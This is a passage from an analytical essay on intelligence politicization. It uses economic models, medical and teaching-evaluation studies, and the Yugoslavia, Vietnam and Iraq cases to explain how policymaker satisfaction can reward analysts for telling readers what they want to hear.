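Most of the forecast proved right. The drafters expected Serbia's attempts to dominate the federation to drive Croatia and Slovenia out, and they expected Serbian leaders to stir up Serb minorities in Croatia and Bosnia. But they also predicted a long revolt in Kosovo, which did not break out at the time, and they underestimated how quickly the country would descend into civil war. The estimate's key judgments, quoted in the State Department Office of the Historian's *The Breakup of Yugoslavia, 1990–1992*, called a full-scale war between the republics unlikely.

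Treverton and Miles describe distractions besides the Soviet Union. Iraq had invaded Kuwait in August, and few people had time for a problem that might be a year away. James Dobbins, then acting head of the State Department's European bureau, recalled that officials would have looked at the estimate and decided to deal with Yugoslavia later. The two senior experts on Yugoslavia, national security adviser Brent Scowcroft and deputy secretary of state Lawrence Eagleburger, had both served in Belgrade and may have been reluctant to believe that a country they knew so well was falling apart. Policymakers were also used to thinking of Yugoslavia in terms of the Cold War, which was ending.

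The estimate also gave them little to work with. Many earlier estimates on Yugoslavia had included a section on US interests, but this one did not, and it set out no policy options. David Gompert of the National Security Council staff said it confirmed what he already knew but did not offer him any course of action whose consequences "would not be horrible." His colleague Robert Hutchings thought the drafters should have asked policymakers what they were thinking and then added scenarios for managing the breakup.

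Davis and others call this kind of work "opportunity analysis." It identifies the weaknesses of foreign leaders, the factors the United States can influence, and the likely results of different American actions. An analyst can describe these results without recommending a policy. Doug MacEachin, a former head of CIA analysis, compared the analyst to a football scout, whose job is to study the opponent so the coach can plan the game, not to predict the final score.

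Van Heuven rejected the criticism. He said that the estimate wasn't meant to determine what policy the administration should adopt, and that it would probably have lost its unanimous support if it had included options. This is a serious objection because, although options might have made the estimate more useful to policymakers, disagreement among the agencies could have weakened its warning.

The Yugoslavia case shows that accuracy is not enough, but it doesn't show that an estimate policymakers liked would have been better. The rejected first draft was wrong, yet it was much closer to what Washington wanted to hear, because the Bush administration wanted Yugoslavia to stay together. If senior officials had rated their satisfaction with each version that autumn, the wrong one might well have scored higher.

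It is also unclear whether closer contact with policymakers would have changed the policy. Dick Cheney, then secretary of defense, did not consider Yugoslavia important enough to US interests to justify military intervention. Another senior official admitted that "we were tired" after the Gulf War and that the Europeans provided a good excuse to stay out. Some policymakers may have understood the warning and decided not to act, in which case the analysts had done their job and the policymakers were responsible for the decision. Gompert, Hutchings and Dobbins gave their interviews in 2014, more than 20 years after the events, and officials looking back on a disaster may find it easier to criticize an unhelpful document than their own inaction.

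### Packaging a judgment without changing it

Richard Betts's distinction between how intelligence is presented and what it concludes shows how the drafters could have helped policymakers without telling them what they wanted to hear. Warner explains that Betts favors the "presentation and packaging of assessments in ways that effectively engage policymakers' concerns" but insists that policy preferences "must never determine intelligence judgments." Betts is willing to call good packaging politicization, in the neutral sense of bringing intelligence into political debate, although most people use the word only for corrupted analysis. According to a review of his book in The American Interest (2007), he quotes the political scientist Robert Jervis's remark that intelligence is easy to keep pure when it is irrelevant.

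The same distinction applies to editing. In a textbook chapter, Pherson and Pherson say managers should make an analyst's draft more focused and compelling, as long as the changes fit the evidence and do not serve a policy.

Van Heuven's drafters could have forecast that Yugoslavia would "probably" dissolve within two years while still opening with what a breakup would mean for the United States and its allies and ending with several ways to manage it. Changing "probably" to "possibly" because Eagleburger disliked the forecast would have let a policymaker's preference determine the judgment. Davis similarly tells analysts in his 2002 paper to frame the question as a policymaker would but answer it as an intelligence professional.

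The distinction is harder to apply when packaging affects what the reader remembers. In the embassy example, the analyst could reasonably put the annex on safe roads and hospitals first, because the official's planners need it immediately. But if the forecast that the ceasefire will collapse is on page nine, a hurried reader may conclude that the ceasefire will hold, even though the forecast's wording hasn't changed. A manager could check for this by giving a colleague only the first page and asking how likely a collapse is.

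### Questions policymakers can answer

If intelligence should respond to policymakers' needs, it makes sense to ask them whether a report addressed a decision they faced, whether it arrived in time and whether they understood it. They can judge these things well, and the questions match what they say they want. The CIA's *Intelligence Community and Policymaker Integration* (2014) notes that, for many policymakers, good support mainly means regular contact and a clear understanding of their needs and deadlines. Dozens of interviews with former policymakers supported this view.

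Specific questions will help analysts more than ratings. If an official says which decision she was working on and when she had to make it, analysts can see whether the report was relevant and on time. An interviewer can also test clarity by asking her what probability the report gave for an event. If the analysts wrote "likely" and she remembers 30 percent, the report didn't convey their judgment to her, even if she rated its clarity 5 out of 5. The interviewer should ask what the report forecast, not whether she agrees with it.

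Questions like these could have helped in the autumn of 1990. Dobbins could have said that the warning had come too early to compete with Kuwait for attention, and Gompert could have said that he needed options. The following spring, before Croatia and Slovenia declared independence in June, Van Heuven could have sent them a short paper that repeated the forecast of violence and included scenarios for managing the breakup.

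## Why can a satisfied reader be a poor judge of an assessment?

Policymakers can say whether a report addressed their decision, arrived on time and made sense. They usually can't say whether it is right, because they rate it within days and the events it forecasts may be months away. If they have to score it anyway, they will compare it with the best information they have, which is often what they already believe. Two economic models show how this can reward analysts for agreeing with their readers, even when those readers are sensible and want the truth. Evidence about real ratings comes from medicine and higher education, where researchers can check people's satisfaction against what happened to them later.

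### Why agreement looks like skill

Suppose the official who wants to reopen an embassy believes that the ceasefire has an 80 percent chance of holding (outcome A) and a 20 percent chance of collapsing (outcome B), which are the correct odds for ceasefires of this kind. Half of the analysts who might write for her are good and read the evidence correctly 90 percent of the time. The other half are poor and read it correctly 60 percent of the time. She doesn't know which kind wrote her report, and she assumes that all analysts honestly report what their evidence points to.

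Imagine 1,000 reports written under these conditions, 500 by good analysts and 500 by poor ones. The ceasefire holds in 800 cases and collapses in 200.

| | Forecast: it will hold (A) | Forecast: it will collapse (B) |
|---|---|---|
| Reports by good analysts | 370 | 130 |
| Reports by poor analysts | 280 | 220 |
| Share written by good analysts | 57% | 37% |

Before an official opens a report on a ceasefire, she thinks there is a 50 percent chance that its author is a good analyst. A forecast that the ceasefire will hold raises her estimate to 57 percent, and a forecast of collapse lowers it to 37 percent. Her reasoning is correct because poor analysts make more mistakes, and since most ceasefires hold, most of those mistakes are false predictions of collapse.

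When a good analyst's evidence points to collapse, the ceasefire collapses in 90 of 130 cases, so the analyst should think collapse 69 percent likely. But an honest report will get a rating of 37 percent, while a report that the ceasefire will hold will get 57 percent. If the analyst chooses the higher rating, the official will become 92 percent confident that the ceasefire will hold, when the analyst thinks the chance is only 31 percent.

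The official doesn't need to be vain or hostile to bad news to give an honest forecast a low rating. When an analyst honestly forecasts a collapse, the official will raise her estimate of its probability only from 20 to 43 percent, because the forecast could have come from a poor analyst. She will still think the forecast is more likely wrong than right.

The penalty for disagreeing grows with the reader's confidence:

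| Reader's initial confidence in A | Rating after a report of A | Rating after a report of B | Chance of B, for a good analyst whose evidence points to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 90% |
| 80% | 57% | 37% | 69% |
| 95% | 59% | 25% | 32% |

A reader with no opinion rates both reports equally, while a reader who is 95 percent sure gives an analyst who disagrees less than half the rating of one who agrees. Scowcroft and Eagleburger, the two senior experts on Yugoslavia, would perhaps have rated the two drafts of the 1990 estimate this way. Their knowledge of the country gave them good reason to trust their own views, and therefore to doubt a drafter who contradicted them.

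Confident readers are often right, too. In the last row, even a good analyst with evidence of a collapse should think that the ceasefire will probably hold. But a 32 percent chance of collapse is more than six times the reader's estimate of 5 percent, and she would surely want to know about it before sending 40 people to the embassy. To show her that risk, a report has to include the probability, not just the prediction that the ceasefire will hold.

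### Slanting the news

*Media Bias and Reputation* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2006) uses the same inference to explain why news outlets slant their reports. In its model, the best outlets learn the truth and report it. Ordinary outlets have only imperfect evidence and can choose what to report. Readers want accurate news but can't tell which kind of outlet they are reading, and every outlet wants readers to think it is one of the best. Ordinary outlets therefore slant their reports toward what their readers already believe. This can leave everyone worse off, including the outlets.

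The embassy official took every report at face value. The readers in this model know that outlets may slant the news, but outlets still slant it. The embassy example can show why. Suppose that good analysts always report honestly and poor ones care only about their ratings. Good analysts forecast that the ceasefire will hold in 370 of their 500 reports, while poor analysts would do so in only 280 if they were honest. A poor analyst can therefore look more like a good one by predicting a collapse less often.

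That temptation disappears only when poor analysts also forecast in 370 reports that the ceasefire will hold. To reach that number, they have to misreport 90 of the 220 cases in which their evidence pointed to collapse. The official then can't use either forecast to judge who wrote it, so she rates every author at 50 percent. Her suspicion has removed the penalty for honest warnings, but poor analysts now withhold about 41 percent of their warnings, some of which would have been right.

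Gentzkow and Shapiro found that news outlets slant their reports less when readers are likely to learn the truth from another source. They also found that competition between independently owned outlets can reduce slant, because one outlet's report may expose the slant in another's. Intelligence agencies lose some of the benefit of such competition if they settle their disagreements before a policymaker sees a joint estimate.

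Analysts can also gain by disagreeing. Kim and Ryu argue in *Yes-Men and No-Men* that a person may defy an instruction to seem talented if nobody else knows how good his information is. In the embassy example, a poor analyst whose evidence points to collapse should still think the ceasefire has a 73 percent chance of holding, because his evidence is so unreliable. If all the poor analysts accept this and never forecast a collapse, every such forecast will come from a good analyst. A reader who knows this will treat any warning of collapse as a sign of talent, so a poor analyst can impress her by inventing one. Agencies that reward dissent for its own sake could therefore get bad analysis too.

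### Guessing what the boss thinks

In the media model, outlets slant toward beliefs that their audience holds openly. In *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, Prendergast (1993) studied firms in which a boss has to judge work subjectively. In the model, as Overcoming Bias' *Why Yes Men* explains it, the boss needs to estimate some number. An employee can produce a better estimate by working harder, and the boss has a rougher estimate of her own. Nobody will ever learn the true number, so the boss can check the employee's work only by comparing it with her own estimate.

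Suppose an analyst is estimating how many missiles a country has, and he loses $10 of his bonus for every missile by which his estimate differs from his manager's. If he has no idea what she thinks, his honest estimate is a good guess at hers, because both are trying to estimate the same thing. More work brings him closer to the truth, and so probably closer to her estimate. In this case, the bonus encourages both effort and honesty.

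Then her assistant tells him that she thinks the number is 60, but his evidence points to 100. He will now lose $400 if he reports 100 and nothing if he reports 60. He may also decide to spend his next free afternoon talking to the assistant instead of studying satellite photographs. If he reports 60, the manager will get her own opinion back and may take it as confirmation.

Prendergast concludes that a firm may do better to give up incentive pay and accept less effort so that its workers stay honest. The wish to conform wastes information even if workers don't mind financial risk, and it tends to move decisions toward the top of the firm. This makes sense, since a manager has less reason to delegate to people who are trying to guess what she would decide.

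Economists disagree about whether firms have to choose between effort and honesty. *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts* (Ewerhart and Schmitz, 2000) shows that a well-designed "integrity contract" can in theory secure both, so subjective evaluation doesn't make yes-men inevitable. But a policymaker who fills in a feedback form is not offering the analyst such a contract, and civil service pay rules would leave an agency little room to write one.

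Overcoming Bias raises a different objection. If the model fully explained yes-men, bosses would hide their opinions until their employees had finished working, because a boss who reveals her estimate loses her only way to reward effort. But bosses who have yes-men usually make their opinions plain. One explanation is that a manager looks incompetent to her own bosses if her subordinates all disagree with her, so she wants her subordinates to know what she thinks.

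This objection makes the model more worrying when applied to intelligence, because policymakers often announce their opinions in speeches, so analysts don't need a hint from an assistant. Policymakers also have superiors to persuade. An assistant secretary who can tell the president that the intelligence agencies share her view is in a stronger position than one who has to explain why they don't.

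Experiments on accountability, reviewed by Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock in 1999, suggest that people who have to justify a judgment to an audience tend to move toward the audience's view if they know it, and often think more carefully if they don't. Tetlock and Mellers, in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, draw on this research to warn intelligence agencies that accountability is "no panacea."

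Block (2001) claims in *Comment on Canice Prendergast's A Theory of 'Yes Men'* that yes-men are mainly a problem in government, because private firms that rely on them lose money and tend to go bankrupt. He has a point about agencies, which don't go out of business when their forecasts are wrong. But Gentzkow and Shapiro's news outlets are private firms, and they slant their reports to keep their customers' trust, so market pressure helps only if customers find out they were misled.

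Another suggestion, from Cummins and Nyman's *Yes Men in Tournaments* (2007), is to have a committee evaluate employees so that no single supervisor's opinion counts for too much. A committee of policymakers judging analysts would work only if its members disagreed with one another. Five officials who had designed the same policy would probably all punish an analyst for the same warning.

### Rating after the event

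The official's rating can be much more reliable if she waits until she knows what happened. In the 1,000 embassy reports, good analysts are right 450 times and poor analysts 300 times, so a correct report has a 60 percent chance of coming from a good analyst. Good analysts are wrong 50 times and poor analysts 200 times, so a wrong report has a 20 percent chance. Her new rating is therefore 60 percent if the report was correct and 20 percent if it was wrong, whatever she believed beforehand.

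A good analyst whose evidence points to collapse still thinks collapse 69 percent likely. The expected ratings are now:

Report a collapse: 0.69 × 60 + 0.31 × 20 = 48 percent.

Report that the ceasefire will hold: 0.31 × 60 + 0.69 × 20 = 32 percent.

The analyst would have gained 20 points by agreeing with the official if she had rated the assessment immediately, but gains 16 points by telling her the truth when she rates it after the event. This change doesn't require the official to be wiser or more open-minded, or the analysts to be more principled.

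A poor analyst with the same evidence would still do better by forecasting that the ceasefire will hold, which is what he should believe. A delayed rating therefore rewards analysts for forecasting what they think will happen, not for dissent itself.

Waiting is useless if the truth doesn't come out. An official who fills in the form six months later, still not knowing whether a foreign leader had planned an attack, can only fall back on what she believed at the start. Suppose that analysts can't tell in advance whether she will learn the outcome. The good analyst gains 16 points from honesty if she does and loses 20 points if she doesn't, so honesty pays only if the chance that she learns the truth is above

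20 / (20 + 16) = 56 percent.

The exact threshold depends on the invented numbers, but it shows that occasional checks may not be enough. Some real assessments would struggle to meet it. ODNI's graders went back to check the Office of Naval Intelligence's judgments and still found 45 percent unclear, which leaves only 55 percent. A policymaker, by contrast, would have to learn the outcome in the ordinary course of work and still be in office to give a rating.

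An analyst whose warning prevented an attack can get a poor rating even when the rating is delayed, because the warning will look like a false alarm. Delayed ratings are most useful for questions with clear answers that a policymaker's own actions can't easily change, such as whether a foreign parliament will pass a budget by June. They are least useful for assessments of secret intentions and for warnings that lead to action, where honest disagreement may be especially valuable.

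### Satisfied patients

Research on patients can show how people actually rate the professionals who serve them, while the models show only what could happen. Like policymakers, patients often can't judge the technical quality of the work they depend on. But medical care, unlike most intelligence, leaves records of spending, hospital stays and deaths that researchers can compare with patients' ratings.

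*The Cost of Satisfaction* (Fenton, Jerant and colleagues, 2012) made this comparison for 51,946 adults in a national survey of American households, all of whom had seen a doctor in the previous year. The patients said how often their doctors had listened carefully, explained things clearly, shown respect and spent enough time with them, and rated their health care from 0 to 10. The researchers combined the five answers into one score and divided the patients into four groups, from least to most satisfied. They then looked at the patients' use of care in the following year and, for 36,428 of them, at death records covering an average of 3.9 years.

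The researchers adjusted for age, income, insurance, smoking, illness, earlier medical spending and other differences. Compared with the least satisfied group, the most satisfied patients had:

- 12 percent higher odds of a hospital stay;
- 8.8 percent higher total medical spending;
- 9.1 percent higher spending on prescription drugs;
- a 26 percent higher risk of death.

They also had 8 percent lower odds of visiting an emergency department, although that difference could have been due to chance.

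One possible explanation is that some doctors please patients by giving them tests and drugs they ask for but don't need. These can cause harm through side effects or needless treatment. Fenton and colleagues cite earlier research in which doctors often agreed to such requests and had more satisfied patients as a result. In another study they cite, doctors whose pay depended more on patient satisfaction were more likely to order advanced scans for new lower back pain. If this explanation is right, the patients were rewarding their doctors for agreeing to their requests.

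The study can't establish that, because the researchers only observed patients and did not assign them to more or less accommodating doctors. Very ill people may depend on their doctors and appreciate them more, in which case illness would explain both the satisfaction and the deaths. The researchers tested this by excluding patients who had three or more chronic diseases and rated their own health as poor. The difference in the risk of death grew to 44 percent, which is evidence against the simplest version of this explanation. The most satisfied patients also reported better physical and mental health on average. An illness that the survey missed could still have affected the result.

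The size of the effect on mortality is a reason for doubt. In a passage quoted in MetaFilter's *I can or can not get no satisfaction*, Brenda Sirovich, a physician who responded to the study, pointed out that this effect is far larger than those on more immediate outcomes such as hospital stays. A rough calculation supports her. About 3.8 percent of the patients died, so a 26 percent higher risk means about one extra death per 100 patients. The most satisfied group had about one extra patient per 100 admitted to a hospital in a year, or perhaps four over the whole period. If unnecessary hospital care explained the deaths, about one in four of these extra admissions would have been fatal. Extra drugs might account for some of the deaths, but the fatality rate still seems too high.

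There are other reasons to be cautious about the study's findings. The risk of death didn't rise steadily with satisfaction, since the two middle groups had almost the same risk as the least satisfied patients. Before the statistical adjustments, average spending in the most and least satisfied groups differed by less than 2 percent, so the 8.8 percent figure depends heavily on those adjustments. ACEP Now, a publication for emergency physicians, concluded from the study that nobody really knows how patient satisfaction relates to other aspects of good care.

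But a later review of 55 studies, *A Systematic Review of Evidence on the Links Between Patient Experience and Clinical Safety and Effectiveness* (Doyle, Lennox and Bell, 2013), generally found that patients who reported better experiences also received safer and more effective care. One plausible reason is that patients who trust their doctors are more likely to take their medicine and come back for checkups. Most of these studies were also observational, so they don't show that satisfaction improves health, but they make it hard to argue that satisfied patients usually get worse care.

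The evidence on medicine therefore supports the fairly modest claim that satisfaction is a weak guide to technical quality. Fenton later told Medscape that in most settings patients can't see the technical quality of their care. He and his colleagues did not recommend ignoring patients' opinions. They noted that doctors can refuse a request and still keep a patient satisfied if they take the underlying worry seriously, although this takes longer. An analyst with bad news could do something similar by explaining the evidence in person, if the policymaker has the time.

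### Students who rate their professors

Universities offer a cleaner test, because some of them assign students to professors at random. *Does Professor Quality Matter?* (Carrell and West, 2010) studied the US Air Force Academy, where students can't choose their professors in required courses. Students in the same course follow the same syllabus and take the same exams, whoever teaches them. They must then take more advanced courses, so weak students can't avoid being tested on material that builds on what they learned. The data covered more than 10,000 students between 2000 and 2007.

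Students were assigned to professors at random, so a professor's high ratings couldn't simply be the result of better or more cheerful students choosing the class. Carrell and West compared how students rated each professor, how well they did in that professor's course, and how well they did in later related courses.

In introductory calculus, professors whose students did well in the course tended to receive better evaluations, but their students tended to do worse in more advanced courses. Less experienced professors raised grades more in the first course, while students of more experienced professors did better later. Carrell and West suggest that the less experienced professors may have stuck closely to the material on the exam, and that the more experienced ones may have given students a deeper understanding.

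The students' ratings did reflect how well they were doing at the time. But they filled in the forms before they reached the advanced courses, so they couldn't take into account how well the professor had prepared them. The embassy official has the same problem when she rates a forecast before she knows whether the ceasefire held.

Results from one military academy may not hold at all universities, but Braga, Paccagnella and Pellizzari (2014), in *Evaluating Students' Evaluations of Professors*, found a similar pattern at Bocconi University in Milan. Students there were also randomly assigned, and professors who prepared them better for later courses received worse evaluations on average. The ratings even varied with the weather. Satisfaction scores may therefore depend little on the work itself.

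Earlier studies, which compared sections of the same course, usually without random assignment, had found that students tended to learn more in sections that rated their instructors highly. Uttl, White and Gonzalez (2017), in *Meta-Analysis of Faculty's Teaching Effectiveness*, reanalyzed these studies and concluded that the favorable results were largely due to small samples and journals' tendency to publish positive findings. The larger studies found little or no relationship between ratings and learning. Overall, this research suggests that ratings are a poor measure of how much students learn. The finding that the best-rated professors do lasting harm comes from fewer studies, but those studies have stronger designs.

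### From patients and students to policymakers

Patients and students are imperfect analogies for policymakers. A senior official may know more about a country than the analyst does, can demand to see the evidence, and may read the analyst's work for years. This should make policymakers better judges than a patient who sees a specialist once. Students also benefit personally from easy grading, and policymakers have no exact equivalent to that interest.

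Policymakers may be worse judges than patients in other ways. A patient who takes the wrong drug may feel ill, but a policymaker may never learn that a forecast was wrong or that the government missed a warning. Unlike most patients, policymakers have often defended a course of action in public before they read the analysis, so an unwelcome report can threaten their reputations as well as contradict their expectations.

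The studies also didn't measure whether people gave higher ratings to professionals who agreed with them. A patient may be satisfied because the doctor was kind, and a student because the class was easy. The research supports the general warning that satisfied people don't always get good results, but the claim that readers mistake agreement for quality depends more on the models.

An agency could test that claim on its own products. Before a policymaker reads a forecast, an interviewer could ask her how likely she thinks the event is, then record her rating of the report after she has read it. Once the outcomes were known, the agency could check whether her ratings had followed the accuracy of the forecasts or their closeness to her first answers. If her ratings over a hundred forecasts mostly followed her first answers, the agency would know not to use those ratings to decide which analysts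 to promote.

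## How does the wish to please change what analysts write?

Ratings that reward agreement give analysts a reason to agree with policymakers. Many people work on a report before anyone rates it, and a policymaker's preference can affect the choice of subject, the search for evidence, the review of the draft and the wording of the judgment. Pillar, who was the national intelligence officer for the Near East and South Asia from 2000 to 2005, thinks this usually happens without anyone ordering it. Analysts learn policymakers' preferences from officials' speeches, from meetings and from reactions to earlier reports.

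Pillar considers direct pressure uncommon and often ineffective, because it is so plainly improper that it angers analysts and gives them an easy case for refusing. An unstated preference is harder to resist because there is no demand to refuse. Analysts who ignore it may receive a biting remark or be accused of not being team players. Senior intelligence officers, who meet policymakers face to face, also risk being excluded from important meetings or losing their jobs, and their caution spreads to their staff. Praise has a similar effect. Pillar writes that analysts prize compliments from senior policymakers, and that these compliments go mostly to reports that support current policy.

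### From a preference to a changed report

An agency can investigate only a small fraction of the questions it might usefully ask, so a policymaker who keeps asking about one subject can shift its attention. Before the US invasion of Iraq in 2003, the Bush administration repeatedly asked the intelligence agencies to look for links between Iraq and al-Qaida. Pillar argues that such requests bias an agency's work as a whole even when every answer is careful, because analysts aren't putting the same effort into other hypotheses.

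If one raw report in 50 falsely suggests a link, perhaps because a source misheard a name, analysts who search 500 reports will find about 10 false leads, and analysts who search 5,000 will find about 100. A policymaker who receives 100 suspicious reports may conclude that the link is real, forgetting that analysts found so many because his requests led them to search more. Analysts can reduce this risk by telling him how many reports they searched.

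Managers can also review unwelcome drafts more strictly, asking tougher questions and sending them back more often, because they know a policymaker may attack the report. Suppose analysts write 100 drafts that support a policy and 100 equally well-argued drafts that undercut it. If managers approve 90 of the first group and 60 of the second, 60 percent of the reports that reach the policymaker will support the policy, even though nobody changed a judgment in any of them.

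Pillar gives an example from the Kennedy administration. In 1962 the intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union probably wouldn't put nuclear missiles in Cuba. The mistake weakened CIA director John McCone's standing at the White House. A few months later, McCone received a pessimistic draft estimate on Vietnam, where the administration was eager to show progress. He sent it back and told the analysts to heed the more optimistic views of military and civilian policy officials, and they revised it accordingly. The situation in Vietnam kept deteriorating for several more months, which proved the first draft right. McCone then apologized to the analysts and promised not to interfere that way again.

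A demanding review is not always politicization. Davis argues in *Tensions in Analyst-Policymaker Relations* that a manager who tightens standards on a sensitive subject is rarely behaving unprofessionally, even if the analyst finds it painful. He also explains why policymakers often ask analysts to reexamine the evidence. When analysts call something unlikely, they usually mean that the odds are about three to one against it, and they are ready to move on, but a policymaker may find a one-in-four chance well worth pursuing.

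Davis and Pillar can both be right, because a manager who asks for more evidence may be enforcing the standards or filtering out unwelcome conclusions. The request is fair only if the manager would have questioned a welcome draft just as closely. An agency could check by comparing how often managers return welcome and unwelcome drafts, although someone would first have to decide which drafts were welcome.

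Small changes in wording are even harder to detect. Most intelligence judgments concern matters of degree, such as how fast an army is growing, and several people revise them. Suppose an analyst thinks a ceasefire has a 72 percent chance of collapsing, and each of five reviewers lowers the figure by four points. The final figure is 52 percent, which is too low to count as "likely" under the tradecraft standards. Each reviewer could defend a four-point change, and none has reversed the judgment. Analysts can also change the impression without changing any figure. "The ceasefire is holding, except in three provinces" sounds more hopeful than "the ceasefire has failed in three provinces."

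Leaving something out can have the same effect. Curlee recalls that in Baghdad in March 2005, a general who was about to speak to the president sat down at her laptop and deleted a graph that showed attacks rising. He asked her to print the new version, and she did. Analysts can also make such cuts on their own. John Gentry, a former Defense Intelligence Agency analyst, described "politicization by omission" during the Obama years, in which analysts left issues out of regular updates because the results might displease their superiors.

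Gentry's account appears in a RAND Corporation study that The Intercept reported on in 2024. The researchers spoke to nearly a dozen current and former intelligence officials and policymakers. They concluded that the agencies tended to introduce bias through self-censorship, and noted that the agencies had an incentive to seek positive feedback to remain relevant. So few interviews can't show how often this happens, but the self-censorship they describe leaves almost no record. If an analyst expects trouble and spends the month on another subject, there is no draft to compare with the published report.

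### Explaining yourself to someone whose views you know

The accountability experiments that Lerner and Tetlock reviewed in 1999 tested part of this process. In one, published in 1983, Tetlock asked people for their thoughts on three controversial social issues, and then for their positions. Some expected their answers to remain anonymous. Others expected to justify them to a liberal, a conservative or someone whose views they didn't know. People who knew the other person's views tended to shift their own positions toward them. Those who expected to justify their answers to someone whose views they didn't know had no easy way to win approval, and they considered more sides of each question.

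The effect also depends on when people learn that they will have to justify their judgments. In another experiment from 1983, Tetlock's subjects read the evidence in a criminal case and judged whether the defendant was guilty. People gave too much weight to whatever evidence came first if they didn't expect to justify their verdict, or if they learned that they would have to only after reading the evidence. Those who knew before reading it largely avoided the mistake. In 1989 Tetlock, Linda Skitka and Richard Boettger found that people who had to justify a position they had already committed themselves to mostly looked for more reasons why they were right.

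In a 1998 study by Lerner, Julie Goldberg and Tetlock, a film clip that made viewers angry led them to recommend harsher punishment in unrelated cases, but the anger had less effect on viewers who expected to justify their decisions. Accountability can therefore limit a person's own bias, although it can also encourage conformity. The 1999 review concluded that people are most likely to think self-critically when they know, before forming an opinion, that they will have to explain it to a well-informed audience that cares about accuracy and whose views they don't know.

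Analysts rarely write for policymakers whose views they don't know, because those views are so often public. If an agency has already published a judgment on the subject, its analysts may also be more stubborn when a policymaker objects, because the agency has a position to defend.

Most of the people in these experiments were students, and few were analysts. Analysts' expertise, training in how to avoid bias, and professional identity built on objectivity should help them resist the wish to please. But they may also have more reason to please than a student talking to a stranger in a laboratory, because they may face the same policymaker for years. The experiments make it plausible that analysts shift toward their readers' known views, but we can't tell from them how far.

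### Four ways of classifying politicization

According to Curlee's summary of *Fixing the Facts*, a book by the political scientist Joshua Rovner, politicization usually starts outside the intelligence agencies, when a leader oversells a policy, stakes his credibility on a threat and then needs the analysis to match. If Rovner is right, the risk of politicization is greatest once a leader has publicly committed to a policy.

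The other classifications categorize what happens next. In *On the Politicization of Intelligence*, Tomes (2015) lists four types of politicization from a textbook by Mark Lowenthal. Analysts may deliberately alter assessments to support a policy, or change their reports after repeated hostile reactions. Policymakers may use procedures to influence what the agencies produce, or choose among competing assessments to suit their agenda. Pillar has only two types, the misleading public use of intelligence and the influence of political preferences on intelligence judgments. Curlee's four are direct manipulation, indirect politicization, cherry-picking and retaliation against analysts.

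| What happens | Lowenthal | Pillar | Curlee |
|---|---|---|---|
| An official demands a different conclusion | No exact match | Influence on judgments | Direct manipulation |
| Analysts soften reports because earlier ones met hostility | A type of its own | Influence on judgments | Indirect politicization |
| An official publicizes only the evidence that helps | Choosing among assessments | Misleading public use | Cherry-picking |
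| Analysts slant a report to suit their own politics | Covered if deliberate and in support of a policy | Influence on judgments, probably less common | No separate type |
| Officials punish analysts for unwelcome work | No separate type | A cost that encourages bending | Retaliation |

Definitions of politicization differ mainly over whether it must be intentional. Lowenthal's first type requires an analyst to alter an assessment deliberately. Pillar also includes adjustments so slight that the analyst doesn't notice making them. Davis's definition, which covers bias for or against a policy, includes distortion caused by conspicuously poor work, even if the analyst had no political motive. An inquiry that looks only for deliberate changes could therefore clear an agency that Pillar would say had politicized its work.

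Curlee treats retaliation as a separate form of politicization because it affects the whole workforce. If an agency fires an analyst over one report, that report may remain unchanged while a hundred colleagues become more cautious about theirs. She includes the Trump administration's dismissals of analysts and revocations of security clearances. Retaliation is more a cause of politicization than a kind of distorted judgment, which may explain why Lowenthal and Pillar don't list it separately.

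### Counting the enemy in Vietnam

In 1967 the Johnson administration and the US military command wanted to show progress in the Vietnam War as public support declined. A high estimate of enemy strength would have implied little progress. Curlee considers the dispute that followed the classic case of direct manipulation. She writes that General William Westmoreland, the American commander, reduced the estimates over the objections of Samuel Adams, a CIA analyst.

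According to Pillar, the agencies reached a lower count of enemy fighters by defining the total to exclude certain militias, although intelligence officers had thought they belonged in it. This kept the total below the figure that the military command was determined not to exceed. The more complete picture appeared only in the footnotes and back pages of the final estimate.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that analysts count 250,000 soldiers and guerrillas and 150,000 militia members. They can report a total of 400,000, or 250,000 by leaving out the militias, and defend either total by pointing to its definition. But officials and journalists will repeat the total, and a president who hears only "250,000" will have the wrong idea of the enemy even if every count in the document is correct.

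This case is politicization because the command had a limit in mind before the agencies settled on the definition, though there can be good reasons to count part-time militias separately from regular troops. Pillar observes that intelligence officers under pressure look for formulas that placate the policymaker but let them tell themselves they kept their integrity. A footnote serves that purpose well. In Curlee's view, the size of the enemy's Tet Offensive a few months later exposed the suppressed numbers.

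Three years before the dispute, analysts at the National Security Agency (NSA) gave the same administration a welcome judgment, apparently without any such negotiation. In August 1964 they had to decide from ambiguous intercepted messages whether North Vietnamese boats had attacked two American destroyers in the Gulf of Tonkin. An NSA historian later called the question an "analytic coin toss." The administration wanted to declare that an attack had occurred, and the analysts said it had. Later research suggests they were wrong. Pillar argues that when the evidence is this evenly balanced, even a vague awareness of what policymakers want can decide the outcome. That may have happened here, but chance alone would also have produced the welcome answer half the time.

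### What the Iraq inquiries asked

The dispute over Iraq is more difficult because the official inquiries found no evidence that analysts gave in to pressure. A Senate committee reported in 2004 that it found no specific cases in which analysts were pressured to change their reporting on Iraq's weapons programs. A commission led by Judge Laurence Silberman and former senator Charles Robb also found no evidence of politicization.

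Pillar, who had been responsible for intelligence on the region, replied that the inquiries were "asking analysts whether their arms had been twisted." In a PBS interview quoted in Truthdig's *CIA Veteran*, he said that real politicization rarely works that way. Dozens of analysts might each have made a judgment slightly less nuanced or dropped a caveat without noticing. Assessments that fitted the policy could also have passed review more easily. An analyst who had made such changes could truthfully have told investigators that nobody had forced her to change her mind.

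Pillar has a good point about the method, but his explanation is hard to disprove. If analysts bend their judgments mostly unconsciously, a denial from an analyst or a whole agency is weak evidence against it. Pillar says that very few cases can be proven, because nobody can know what an agency would have written under a different policy. He also acknowledges that the belief that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction was widely shared, so many analysts might have reached the same wrong conclusion under a president who had no interest in invading.

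Successive drafts would provide better evidence than interviews. Investigators could compare how often reviewers removed expressions of doubt from drafts about Iraq's weapons and from drafts about a country where policymakers had no strong preference. If they removed doubts much more often from the Iraq drafts, that would support Pillar even if every analyst denied feeling pressure. The count would still miss doubts that analysts never wrote down.

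The inquiries' finding still has some value, because if managers had ordered many analysts to reverse their conclusions, some analysts would probably have said so. But the Senate committee postponed a deeper investigation of how the administration had presented the intelligence, which Tomes describes as a compromise between Democrats and the Republicans who controlled the Senate. When the committee published the report of that investigation in 2008, its Democratic chairman, John Rockefeller, said the administration had repeatedly presented intelligence as fact when it was "unsubstantiated, contradicted, or even non-existent."

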